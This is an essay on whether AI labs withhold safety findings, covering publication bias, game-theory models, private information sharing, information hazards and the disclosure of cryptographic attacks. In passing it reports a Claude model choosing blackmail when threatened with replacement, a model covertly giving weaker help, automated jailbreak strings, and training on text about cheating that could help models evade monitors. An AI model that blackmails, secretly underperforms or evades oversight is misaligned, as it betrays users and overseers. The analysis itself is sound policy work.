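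These cases show that labs do not bury every embarrassing finding. They are weaker evidence against the idea that labs choose carefully which ones to publish, because most of the papers also had something to offer the company. Anthropic could show that its competitors' models behaved just as badly, and OpenAI could present reading a model's reasoning as a promising way to catch misbehavior. The victims of the break-ins might have revealed them anyway, as Hugging Face had already begun to do.

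Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues describe in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) how a company can skew the public's view without faking anything, by publishing true results about benefits and about remedies that worked while withholding the rest. They give examples from social media, tobacco and asbestos companies. Their evidence about AI is slight and includes a one-line account of the Gebru dispute that omits Google's side.

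### Ordinary reasons for silence

A lab can have a lot of unpublished safety research that nobody suppressed. Many results are small improvements on earlier work, or apply only to a model that the company is about to retire. Writing one up also takes time that the researchers usually need for the next model. University researchers often leave results unpublished too, as the clinical trials at California universities showed. Some safety research can also be used to make models more capable, and some would help an attacker, which gives a lab reason to withhold it.

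These reasons could account for most of what the labs do not publish, and outsiders have no way to check. They also overlap with less innocent ones. A scientist who expects a long argument with the lawyers will decide that a paper is not worth the time, and her manager can truthfully say that nobody blocked it. The fear that Korbak and colleagues described at OpenAI could also lead scientists to write fewer papers, and no record would link the missing papers to the dismissals.

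Unpublished findings do not always stay inside the company. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally among people who know one another. This kind of sharing may help a rival lab in the same city, but it is of little use to a university team or a developer in China.

### What counting papers can show

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, provide the most useful numbers on what companies publish. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Most came from OpenAlex, a public database of research, and the rest from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites. With help from an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety or reliability, 383 from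 the companies and 795 from the universities.

Most comparisons divided each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. On this basis, safety and reliability made up 16 percent of the companies' papers and 12 percent of the universities'. Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any of the universities. Other researchers cited the companies' generative AI papers an average of 78 times, against 22 for the universities' papers. A lab that withholds a paper may therefore deprive the field of more than a university would, though citations also reflect a company's fame.

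Strauss and colleagues are more critical of the subjects that companies choose. They searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks that appear once people are using a product, such as misinformation and medical use. These words appeared in 4 percent of the companies' papers and 6 percent of the universities'. They blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with extinction that draws attention away from present harms. The table gives their counts for six subjects as papers per 1,000 published, with the number of papers in brackets.

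| Subject | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 15 (53) | 5 (8) |
| Medicine | 15 (53) | 6 (9) |
| Finance | 10 (36) | 6 (9) |
| Factual and coding errors | 8 (28) | 16 (24) |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 4 (16) | 4 (6) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 4 (15) | 5 (7) |

Companies publish at a much lower rate than universities on misinformation, medicine and finance, at about the same rate on persuasion and auditing, and at twice the rate on errors. Companies may avoid misinformation because it embarrasses them, but errors, on which they publish more, also embarrass them. Universities have medical and business schools, which could explain much of the gap in medicine and finance. There are so few company papers on each subject that a handful more would change these comparisons. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from either companies or universities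 on whether people become addicted to chatbots or form relationships with them, although lawsuits already alleged such harm.

The study also found signs that publication of AI research overall fell between 2023 and 2024, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind. That drop fits the Financial Times report, but it also fits DeepMind's change from a pure research lab into the developer of Gemini, which left its scientists less time for papers. The study excludes system cards, where companies put many of their worst results, and it ends just before DeepMind's embargo became public.

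### Why the missing papers need a register

Outsiders cannot tell how many papers a company has refused to publish, even from a perfect count of those it published, because that count also depends on how many studies the company began and what share its scientists wrote up. Suppose one lab begins 100 safety studies in a year, its scientists write up 60, and managers approve 45. Another lab begins 50, its scientists write up 46, and managers approve all but one. The first lab refused 15 papers and the second refused one, yet both published 45.

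Bak-Coleman and colleagues infer from leaked documents, including some from Meta, that technology companies have suppressed much more. They may be right, but people leak the cases that disturb them most, so leaks are a poor guide to how common suppression is. In the 2024 open letter on the right to warn, staff said that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about their systems' limits and risks (Robson, 2024, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff warn AI may lead to human extinction*). That is surely true of any company that tests its products, and it doesn't show how much of the information is finished research that a manager refused to release.

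In medicine, a list of studies begun has revealed how many unfavorable results went unpublished. In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the published literature on 12 antidepressants with the FDA's files, which covered 74 trials because the manufacturers had to submit them all. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and the companies had published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were unpublished, 11 had been published in a form that made the drug look effective, and only three had been published as failures. In the published literature, 94 percent of the trials appeared to have succeeded, compared with 51 percent in the FDA's files.

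A record of every study run can also show that managers are not to blame for missing findings. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed 221 survey experiments that an American programme had run for academic researchers. The programme kept a record of each experiment, which made it possible to trace those that were never published. Studies with strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than studies that found nothing, mainly because researchers had not bothered to write up the null results. Readers who saw only a count of journal articles would have found the same shortage of null results, but might well have blamed the journals.

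An AI lab could keep small experiments from filling a register by adding a project only when it does something managers already see, such as requesting a large amount of computing power or circulating a report outside the team. The lab would also record each draft that enters publication review and the outcome. The review log alone would show the share of finished papers refused. The earlier entries would include projects that ended before anyone wrote a draft. These matter because Google's "sensitive topics" procedure applied before the research began.

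Labs would object that register entries reveal their plans. For some medical devices, American law already keeps a trial's entry out of public view until the FDA clears the device for sale. An AI lab could likewise file sealed entries with a regulator or an outside evaluator, which would publish only the yearly number of projects begun, drafts sent into review, and drafts that came out, with the average delay. An evaluator with access to the lab's internal systems could compare a sample of its computing records with the register, making it harder for the lab to leave out awkward projects.

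Totals of refused papers would show how common refusal is, but not how much each refusal matters. A lab that refused one paper in fifty would look good even if that paper reported a failing safeguard. Someone outside the company would still have to read the refused drafts, or at least a sample of them, to check whether the lab's stated reasons were true.

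## Whether publishing safety findings puts a lab at a disadvantage

A manager who refuses to approve a safety paper may be worried about competitors rather than trying to hide a danger. A lab that publishes its safety findings gives them to rivals that publish nothing, and takes on burdens that those rivals avoid. If the burdens are large, a lab that gave its scientists a protected right to publish could lose ground to less careful labs, which would harm the public as well as the lab's shareholders.

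Publishing can put a lab at a disadvantage in three ways. Rivals may copy a useful method, as OpenAI did with Google's transformer. Customers may think worse of a lab that discloses a fault than of competitors that kept quiet about the same one. Scientists also spend weeks preparing a paper when they could be working on the next model.

A paper on a failing safeguard would teach rivals little about building a better model, because it describes a failure, but a competitor's sales team could quote it to customers. The staff time spent on publishing is the easiest disadvantage to limit. A protected publication right stops a lab from vetoing a paper but doesn't oblige it to pay for the writing, and a short technical note takes much less work than a conference paper.

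### Headlines about blackmail

When Anthropic disclosed the blackmail test of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, journalists put the result in their headlines, including Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) and the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed*. The BBC's article explained that the model had only two options in the test, blackmail or accepting its replacement. Neither headline mentioned this, or that the model strongly preferred ethical options, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge, when Anthropic gave it more choices.

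*When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes a social media backlash over another of Anthropic's tests, in which the model reported its users' apparent wrongdoing to the authorities. Some people said the results made them distrust both the model and the company. Goldman praises Anthropic's openness but thinks the reaction will probably make other companies less forthcoming.

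A month later Anthropic published its comparison of 16 models. Willison notes in *Agentic Misalignment* that Anthropic stressed the problem was not unique to its own models. Until then the public had reason to think Claude was unusually dangerous, although Anthropic had simply looked for the fault and reported it.

The damage does not seem to have lasted, since investors valued Anthropic very highly when it listed its shares 18 months later. But the company might have made more sales without the headlines, and only its sales records could show whether customers left.

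Anthropic had a similar experience in June 2026 with the system card for Claude Fable 5. The card disclosed that the model would give deliberately weaker help with some work on developing frontier language models, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. After critics objected, the company decided to make the restriction visible (Fortune, 2026). This was a product rule, not a safety finding, but a company deciding whether to publish a finding faces a similar choice. Anthropic could probably have avoided the argument by leaving the rule out of the card, but its users would have been worse off.

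A lab that publishes safety problems in its own models looks worse than rivals whose models nobody has tested. The disadvantage shrinks when someone runs the same test on the rivals' models too and publishes all the results, as Anthropic did in June 2025.

### A publishing game

A small game shows why labs might stay silent even if they would all gain from openness. The numbers are made up for illustration.

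Suppose labs A and B each decide whether to publish their safety findings. A lab that publishes loses 2 points and gives the other lab 3, because the other lab can fix its own models sooner. Both labs score 0 if neither publishes and 1 if both do. If only A publishes, A scores −2 and B scores 3.

Suppose two labs, A and B, each decide whether to publish their safety findings. If B publishes, A scores 3 by staying silent and 1 by publishing. If B stays silent, A scores 0 by staying silent and −2 by publishing. A therefore does better by staying silent whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so neither publishes and both score 0. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A binding rule that made both labs publish would leave each 1 point better off.

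The competition objection is therefore a good argument against asking one lab to publish alone, but it can also be an argument for a rule that binds every lab. An executive who says her company would publish if its competitors did has a reason to support such a rule.

Now add a lab C that the rule does not cover. C reads everything that A and B publish, and publishes nothing.

| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
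|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody publishes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A publishes | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| The rule binds A and B | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| The rule binds all three | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A and B each gain 1 point from the rule even though C free-rides, so the free-riding alone does not make the rule a mistake. But the labs were level before, and C now leads by 5 points. C also has no reason to join, since joining would cut its score from 6 to 4, even though it would raise A's and B's scores by 3 points each.

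People who worry about foreign competitors usually have in mind a lab like C, often a Chinese one. Their worry is justified if A and B care enough about their lead. Suppose that each lab loses a fraction *w* of every point its rivals score. With only two labs, the rule is worth 1 − *w* to each, so both benefit if *w* is less than 1. If C is outside the rule, B scores 1 and C scores 6, so the rule is worth only 1 − 7*w* to A. The rule then makes A worse off if *w* is more than one seventh.

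In a growing market, *w* may be small, because one lab's new customers need not come from another. A government that sees AI as a contest for military power would choose a much larger value. Nobody has measured *w*, and the result also depends on how useful the findings are. If a paper gave the other lab only 1 point, the two-lab rule would leave each lab 1 point worse off. With five labs inside the rule, each would gain if a paper that made its publisher lose 2 points gave each of the other four more than half a point.

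Real labs in C's position differ from the C in the game. The best-known Chinese developers publish little about safety but release open-weight models, which American companies can study for free. Foreign labs can also be bound by the rules, since the EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever it is based. And A and B may want C to be safer, because a disaster caused by C's model could harm people everywhere and might lead governments to restrict the whole industry.

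### What rivals do with safety research

A lab that learns how to make its AI systems safer may use the knowledge to build more powerful ones. Political scientist Robert Trager and four colleagues studied this possibility in a model that Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains. In the model, each company trades safety against performance. If researchers discover a cheap way to make many AI systems safer and tell every company, each company could build the same system as before with less risk, or a more powerful one with the same risk. Competition pushes companies towards the more powerful system and can wipe out the entire safety gain.

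A shared safety improvement still reduces total risk if companies are already building systems so powerful that going further would cost too much. Small improvements may therefore help most among companies that care little about safety, since these companies are already close to that point. A shared improvement can also increase total risk, but Modeling Cooperation thinks the conditions for this are very unlikely to hold in practice.

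If the model is right, sharing a good safety method hurts the publisher more than it seems to and helps the public less, because rivals use part of the safety gain to move faster. Some safety methods also directly make AI models more capable. But the model covers improvements in safety, not findings that a safeguard is failing. A rival that reads about a failing safeguard learns that its own product may be riskier than it thought, which gives it a reason to be more careful.

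A safety paper can also reveal how far ahead its publisher is. The paper on the failing safeguard would tell rivals that the lab has a model able to work for more than six hours. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, examine what happens when competitors learn such things. In their model, two countries race to build a dangerous technology:

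- Country *i* has capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*, so safety slows it down.
- Its chance of beating country *j* is *e*^(*mk*ᵢ) / (*e*^(*mk*ᵢ) + *e*^(*mk*ⱼ)). The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. At 0 the race is a coin toss, and at very high values the better performer almost always wins.
- The winner uses the technology safely with probability *s*. Otherwise a disaster hits both countries.
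- Winning safely is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0. If the rival wins safely, the loser gets 1 − *η*, where *η* measures hostility between the two.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared races in which each country knows only its own capability with races in which both capabilities are public. Public knowledge can make a race safer if countries discover a wide gap and compete less, but it can make a race more dangerous if they discover they are close and cut safety to win. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap in capability divided by *η*. If *η* is 0.9, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with a gap of 0.45 and 90 percent with a gap of 0.09.

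Overall, public knowledge made the race safer unless a lead was highly decisive. The leading AI labs are close together, so publication could be harmful if the first to build a far more powerful AI model would win nearly everything, and nobody knows whether it would. *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of the work, concludes that public knowledge of capabilities seems beneficial at least in the early, uncertain stages. It also cautions against relying too heavily on any single theoretical model, including the researchers' own.

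Another model gives a reason to prefer openness. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh on two companies that share a risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance. In their model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the companies to keep to a slower pace. A company has more reason to hold back if it can see that its rival is doing the same.

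Falling behind may make a lab less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. Players who were behind chose it more often, and players also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. If publishing safety findings set a lab back, the lab might therefore take more risks to recover. However, the players were not running companies, and the experiment did not measure how far a safety paper would set a lab back.

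*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when rival countries use new technologies before learning to make them safe. In the model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the country that is behind is not very capable, that country uses a risky technology only if it catches up. On this account, a paper that helps a foreign lab prevent accidents is much less worrying than one that helps it catch up.

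### What companies have done in other industries

The best evidence on how companies react when rivals use their science comes from patents. In *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (*American Economic Review*, 2021), Arora, Belenzon and Sheer studied 3,807 American manufacturing firms between 1980 and 2015. They matched about 800,000 papers by the firms' scientists with the patents that cited them. They counted research as useful to a firm when the firm's own patents cited it, and as leaked when a competitor's patents did, giving the competitor's citations more weight if the two firms sold similar products.

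Arora and colleagues found that firms published more when their own inventors used their science and less when rivals did. A simple comparison could mislead, because a promising new field may increase both a firm's papers and its rivals' patents, so they also used differences in research tax credits, which affect how much rivals patent for reasons unrelated to the firm's own science. On that estimate, one more citation of a firm's research by a rival was associated with about 0.21 fewer papers a year, and one more by the firm itself with about 0.33 more. The average publishing firm produced 19 papers a year. The stock market also valued a firm's research less when rivals used it. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved cause and effect.

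The pressure on firms not to publish has probably grown. In 1990, firms' patents cited their own research and rivals' research about equally often, but by 2015 they were twice as likely to cite rivals' research, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021).

The study supports the fear that rivals will copy useful methods. It is much weaker evidence about papers that report a failure, because these seldom lead to a patent. It also counts only published papers, so it can't show whether a firm did less research or kept more of it secret.

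Self-driving cars are a closer comparison, because the companies compete on safety. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examines why these companies rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes beyond what the law requires. It draws on interviews in 2023 with twelve people from twelve organisations, most of them engineers or researchers who worked with the data every day.

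The interviewees agreed that sharing data would be useful. One thought it made little economic sense for so many companies to drive around the San Francisco Bay Area collecting the same data. But the interviewees were mainly afraid of what rivals could work out from it, such as how a company defines a dangerous event, how it designs its sensors and software, and where its cars tend to fail. "The data is the new gold," said one, who thought the first company to develop solutions would be the first to reach the market. The data could also raise questions about who was legally to blame for a crash. The interviewees didn't think privacy was a serious obstacle, since companies already blur faces.

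Sandhaus and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, so their interviewees may have been unusually open, and secrecy may be stronger than the study found. They relied on interviews and did not observe companies refusing requests for data. Still, the interviews show that companies can treat safety as a trade secret even though they accept that road safety is a public good.

An AI safety paper usually reveals less than a crash database. A scientist can report that a safeguard fails after six hours without releasing the logs, the prompts or the design. The interviewees' reasons therefore apply strongly to a lab's raw records but only partly to its conclusions. Their fear of exposing failures does apply to the conclusions, and a lab that sells its models as the safest has the most to lose from publishing them.

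### What the publisher gains

Labs publish a good deal of safety research though no rule requires it, so publishing must sometimes help a lab more than it hurts it. In the game, a lab would publish when no other lab did if doing so brought it more than 2 points in other ways.

Publishing can help a firm recruit, as Stern's study of biologists' job offers suggested, and can also impress customers, investors and regulators. Arora and colleagues reasoned that if reputation were the main benefit, a firm's value should rise when other companies cited its work, because the citations would confirm the work's quality. They found that a firm's value fell when rivals cited its work, so for most firms the reputational gain was probably smaller than the loss.

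A lab can also gain influence over the standards that everyone must later meet. Before the release of Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic product leader told Goldman that the company wanted to put pressure on all labs to improve safety, in what it calls a "race to the top". Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within nine months, though they might have done so anyway. California later required large developers to have such a framework, so Anthropic had to adjust less than a company starting from nothing. Sandhaus and colleagues likewise argue that car companies have an interest in helping to write the tests that regulators and the public will use to judge them.

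A company can give away a valuable safety invention and prosper. Volvo let other carmakers use its patent on the modern seat belt, which has reportedly saved millions of lives, and doing so still helps its reputation for safety.

These benefits are largest for papers that present a working method or a fault that every company shares, and smallest for a paper showing that the lab's own model is worse than its competitors'. Such a paper could build trust if readers knew that the lab published all its results, but they can't know this without a record of the papers it refused to publish. A lab acting in its own interest will therefore publish safety papers regularly, but the ones it leaves out are likely to include those that customers most need.

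### Sharing findings in private

Labs could avoid much of the cost by warning one another confidentially. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit founded in 2023, runs a system for doing so. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to congressional testimony by its director, Meserole (2026). In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* sets out:

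- weaknesses in models or safeguards, such as ways to get round them
- attempts to break into models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or hacking

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three, including collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum did not say how many findings each company had contributed or what any company had changed as a result.

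The failing safeguard would fit the agreement well because other members could check for the same weakness in their own products. The lab would avoid headlines, and C would learn nothing. In the game, A and B would each score 1 and C would score 0.

However, each member still does best in any single round by receiving warnings and giving none. Dealing with one another repeatedly can keep them sharing. Suppose labs A and B each earn 1 point in every round in which both share. If A holds back once, it earns 3 in that round, but B then stops sharing for good and A earns nothing more. If A values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, continued sharing is worth 1 / (1 − *d*). That is at least 3 when *d* is two thirds or more, so a patient lab keeps sharing.

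This works only if B notices that A held back, and B cannot know about a finding that A never mentioned. Requiring each member to contribute something would not solve this, because a lab could share its minor findings and withhold the serious ones.

Private sharing also leaves out most of the people who could use the findings. Developers outside the Forum, such as France's Mistral and the Chinese companies, receive nothing, although the Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier companies. University researchers cannot check the results, and a hospital cannot use them to choose between models. The agreement also does not help a scientist whose employer decides not to share her finding. Private sharing can reasonably replace publication when a few companies need to fix a flaw quickly, but it is a poor substitute when the public needs to know which model is safe.

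Antitrust law, which bars agreements between competitors that restrain trade, also limits what the members can do together. Before they signed the agreement, the Forum worked with their lawyers to define what they could share, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Exchanging technical warnings carries little legal risk in the United States. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because it is very different from sharing prices or business plans.

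The antitrust risk is greater if labs agree on what to do about a warning. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected public safety as a justification for restricting competition. Courts might also reject that defence from labs that jointly postponed a type of model because of a shared finding, unless the government had authorised the delay.

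Companies can also use cooperation on safety to delay improvements. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers over an agreement to share pollution-control technology, alleging that they had used the agreement to avoid competing to develop and install the equipment. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI labs that privately told each other about a weakness might similarly find it convenient if none of them announced it. A law requiring every lab to publish would avoid both problems, because the labs would not need to agree on anything among themselves.

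## Whether safety findings can be published without spreading danger

The risk that someone could use a safety finding to do harm may give a lab a better reason than competition to withhold it. A manager may raise this objection purely out of concern for the public, so it can come up even at a lab that takes its mission seriously.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011) for a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable person can develop without the details, and sometimes just from proof that something is possible. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something potent that is already public, because an attacker then doesn't have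 to search for it among many other options.

Bostrom's list of information hazards also includes harms to whoever holds the information. A competitiveness hazard is the risk that a rival learns something and grows stronger, and he also lists an embarrassment hazard. A manager could therefore correctly call a paper an information hazard when only the company stands to lose. Bostrom did not try to weigh the harms he listed against the benefits of publishing. A manager who uses the label still has to show that the risk falls on the public and outweighs what readers would gain.

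### The parts of a finding

Most safety findings have four parts: that a problem exists, how severe it is, how to reproduce it and how to fix it. Different readers need different parts. The table applies this to the case of the scientist whose safeguard stops working when a model runs for many hours.

| Part | In the scientist's paper | Who needs it | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The safeguard weakens during long tasks | Customers, regulators, other labs | A hint about where to look |
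| Severity | It fails after about six hours, in a stated share of runs | Customers deciding whether to rely on it | An idea of how long to persist |
| Reproduction | The prompts, tasks and settings that caused the failure | Scientists checking the result, engineers testing other products | Most of a working attack |
| Fix | A change that keeps the safeguard working | Other labs | Usually little |

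The danger in publishing a safety finding usually comes from the instructions for reproducing the problem, which spare an attacker most of the work. A hospital choosing a model needs to know that a safeguard fails, but it doesn't need the prompts that defeat it.

The parts are not always separable. An attacker who reads "after about six hours" knows how long to keep the model busy, so the statement of severity reveals some of the method. A fix can also reveal the flaw it removed, since attackers compare programs before and after an update. Some ideas are so simple that a skilled reader can work out the details from the idea alone, such as Bostrom's example of using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Even a one-sentence announcement of such a finding may be dangerous until a defence is ready.

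Leaving out the instructions also makes a paper harder to verify, because other scientists check a result by reproducing it. The most dangerous details in a paper are often the best evidence for its findings.

Many safety findings offer an attacker almost nothing. Anthropic published the code for its blackmail tests, but a criminal would learn little from it except that models sometimes behave badly in simulated workplaces. However, labs train models on text from the internet, so a detailed account of how a monitor catches misbehaviour could help a later model avoid detection. In January 2025 Anthropic researchers found that training a model on invented documents that only discussed cheating could make it cheat more or less often, depending on their content, though later training removed the worst effects. This is a reason to keep a monitor's inner workings out of a paper, but a poor reason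 to hide that the monitor missed something.

### An attack on a scheme nobody used

Two decisions in 2026 show how a lab's choice about whether to publish can depend on who would be exposed. Both concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and verifies who sent it. Labs test models before release for the ability to find flaws in cryptographic algorithms, because that ability helps show how dangerous a model could be.

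HAWK is a digital signature scheme, which lets a computer check that a message is authentic. Researchers at Leiden University and a Dutch research institute helped design it to withstand future quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering it as a standard, and it had survived two years of expert review.

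Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. The researcher who guided the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Experts had thought that recovering a key from the smallest version of HAWK would take about 2^64 steps, but the new attack needed 2^38, or about 67 million times fewer. Larger keys remained impractical to attack.

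Anthropic published all four parts of this finding, including the full method and working code. The Hacker News (2026) noted that the public code recovers keys only for the smallest version. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that code is so useful here because anyone can run it and see whether it recovers keys. Anthropic also published a second attack, on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher, that nobody can run in practice. The model found that attack in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

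Anthropic decided it could publish the attack mainly because nobody was using HAWK. NIST runs its competition in public so that people can find flaws before a scheme protects anything. Anthropic told the designers in June, gave the US government and industry partners advance copies, and posted the attack to NIST's public mailing list when it released the papers on 28 July. The designers withdrew the promising scheme the next day, but nobody's data was exposed.

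Anthropic ended its account by asking what researchers should do if a model found a flaw with immediate real-world effects. It thought academia, government and industry would all have to help answer that question.

### Weaknesses in cryptography that people rely on

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company, while testing models it had not released, had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms on which internet security partly depends. Neither company thought the public was in immediate danger, but both urged everyone to move faster to NIST's newer standards, which use different mathematics. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods.

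They also withheld the exact timeline of the discoveries. This makes sense as a precaution against an idea hazard, because knowing how quickly a model had succeeded could help another developer judge whether to try the same search.

The companies had much more reason for caution than Anthropic did with HAWK. People depend on the affected systems, and replacing them is slow. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have plenty of skilled engineers, don't expect to finish replacing theirs until the first half of 2027. Replacing an algorithm also cannot protect messages that someone has already recorded, hoping to decrypt them later.

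But use alone does not explain the decision. On 30 November Anthropic had published a new quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST standards that organisations are now adopting. A group of independent cryptographers concluded in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack needs vastly more computation than existing ones against those standards. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions, so no attacker could use the result, which is why Anthropic could publish it.

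The decision to withhold a method therefore depends on whether somebody could use it before defenders are ready. The companies said the December weaknesses posed no immediate threat either, so they may have expected others to improve the attacks. They may also have deferred to the US government, which they had consulted closely on what to disclose and when. Outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more.

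The silence had drawbacks. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes an "information vacuum" that people filled with speculation, including fears that banks and much of the internet would be vulnerable within weeks. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they could not identify the weaknesses either.

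Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collects guesses from people who might know more. The chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both of the main kinds of encryption on the web were affected. The software developer Filippo Valsorda studied which algorithms the National Security Agency (NSA) flagged in its guidance and inferred that the secret might be a non-quantum attack on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. If he is right, the advice on how to fix the problem revealed part of what the companies were hiding. Bostrom had warned that clumsy secrecy can backfire this way, because people infer that a hidden idea must be valuable.

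Soghoian fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that cost more and cause outages. While the algorithms remain unnamed, operators whose systems are not affected cannot find out that they have time to plan. Naming the algorithms would give attackers a target, but public guesses have already given them several, so keeping the names secret now protects less than keeping the methods secret.

### When publication helps defenders

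Publishing a dangerous finding can still make people safer if defenders get more use out of it than attackers do. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out what this depends on. Their account comes down to five questions:

- Would attackers have learned the same thing anyway?
- Could they understand it and put it to use?
- Would publication lead more people to work on a defence?
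- Is an effective defence possible?
- How hard is it to get the defence to everyone who needs it?

There are often good reasons to publish flaws in ordinary software. Attackers search for the same flaws, the developer can usually correct the code, and users can install the update. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers adopted this conclusion from computer security without checking whether it held for AI.

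The comparison with software security holds only partly, because an AI model has no faulty line of code for an engineer to correct. The developer can train the model further or add a filter, but close variants of an attack may still work. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues published an automated way to generate strings of characters that made chatbots answer harmful requests. They had warned the companies, which could block the published strings but not every string the method might produce. Google DeepMind had the same trouble defending Gemini.

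A lab that runs a model on its own servers can fix it for every customer at once, whereas people may leave a software update uninstalled for years. Nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. But anyone with a copy can already remove the safeguards, so one more paper on how to do it may add little danger.

Other findings concern what a model can help people attack, and people outside the lab must then provide the defence. Engineers could repair the software flaws that defenders found with Claude Mythos Preview, but protecting people from a pathogen may require a new vaccine, which takes many months to reach them. A paper on how a model helped with a pathogen should therefore leave out far more detail than one on how a model found a bug.

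The answers to the five questions are mixed for the December weaknesses. Two labs found them separately, and the best Chinese models are only about three months behind, so others can probably find them too. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," Soghoian told Reuters, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues that testing cryptography makes it stronger (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026).

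These are good arguments against stopping the research, but they do not show that a lab should publish an attack immediately. An effective defence exists but takes months to spread, so even a short head start is useful. Labs can use that time by announcing the problem and the remedy early and publishing the attack method later. But if rivals really are three months behind, they could find the attack well before June 2027, while the companies are still migrating.

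### Who should judge the hazard

A company that withholds a method to protect its sales can say it is protecting the public, and readers cannot check this without seeing what was withheld. The scientist is not a neutral judge either, because publication can affect their career.

The NSA protects American systems but also breaks foreign codes, so it may have reasons to keep a weakness secret. Soghoian argues that nobody without access to classified information can say whether the agency already knew about the December weaknesses. He also criticises the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which the US government uses to decide whether to disclose the flaws it finds, as biased. He wants cryptographers to receive briefings and be free to discuss them, and he wants NIST to speak for the government. He understands that the experts who know the details are currently sworn to secrecy and would risk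 losing access if they spoke.

Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the NSA was considering requiring that it see significant AI findings on code-breaking first, and that people who do sensitive work of this kind hold security clearances. They said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused their AI cryptography research at the agency's request. One source warned that some foreign cryptographers might be unable to read their own work once the government classified it. Sam Altman said the government was right to make these decisions, but he called encryption "a little bit of special case". His argument does not extend to a finding that a model hides its reasoning.

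A better-known attempt to use an independent judge comes from biology. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely passes between people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US government, which had funded the work through the National Institutes of Health, asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers.

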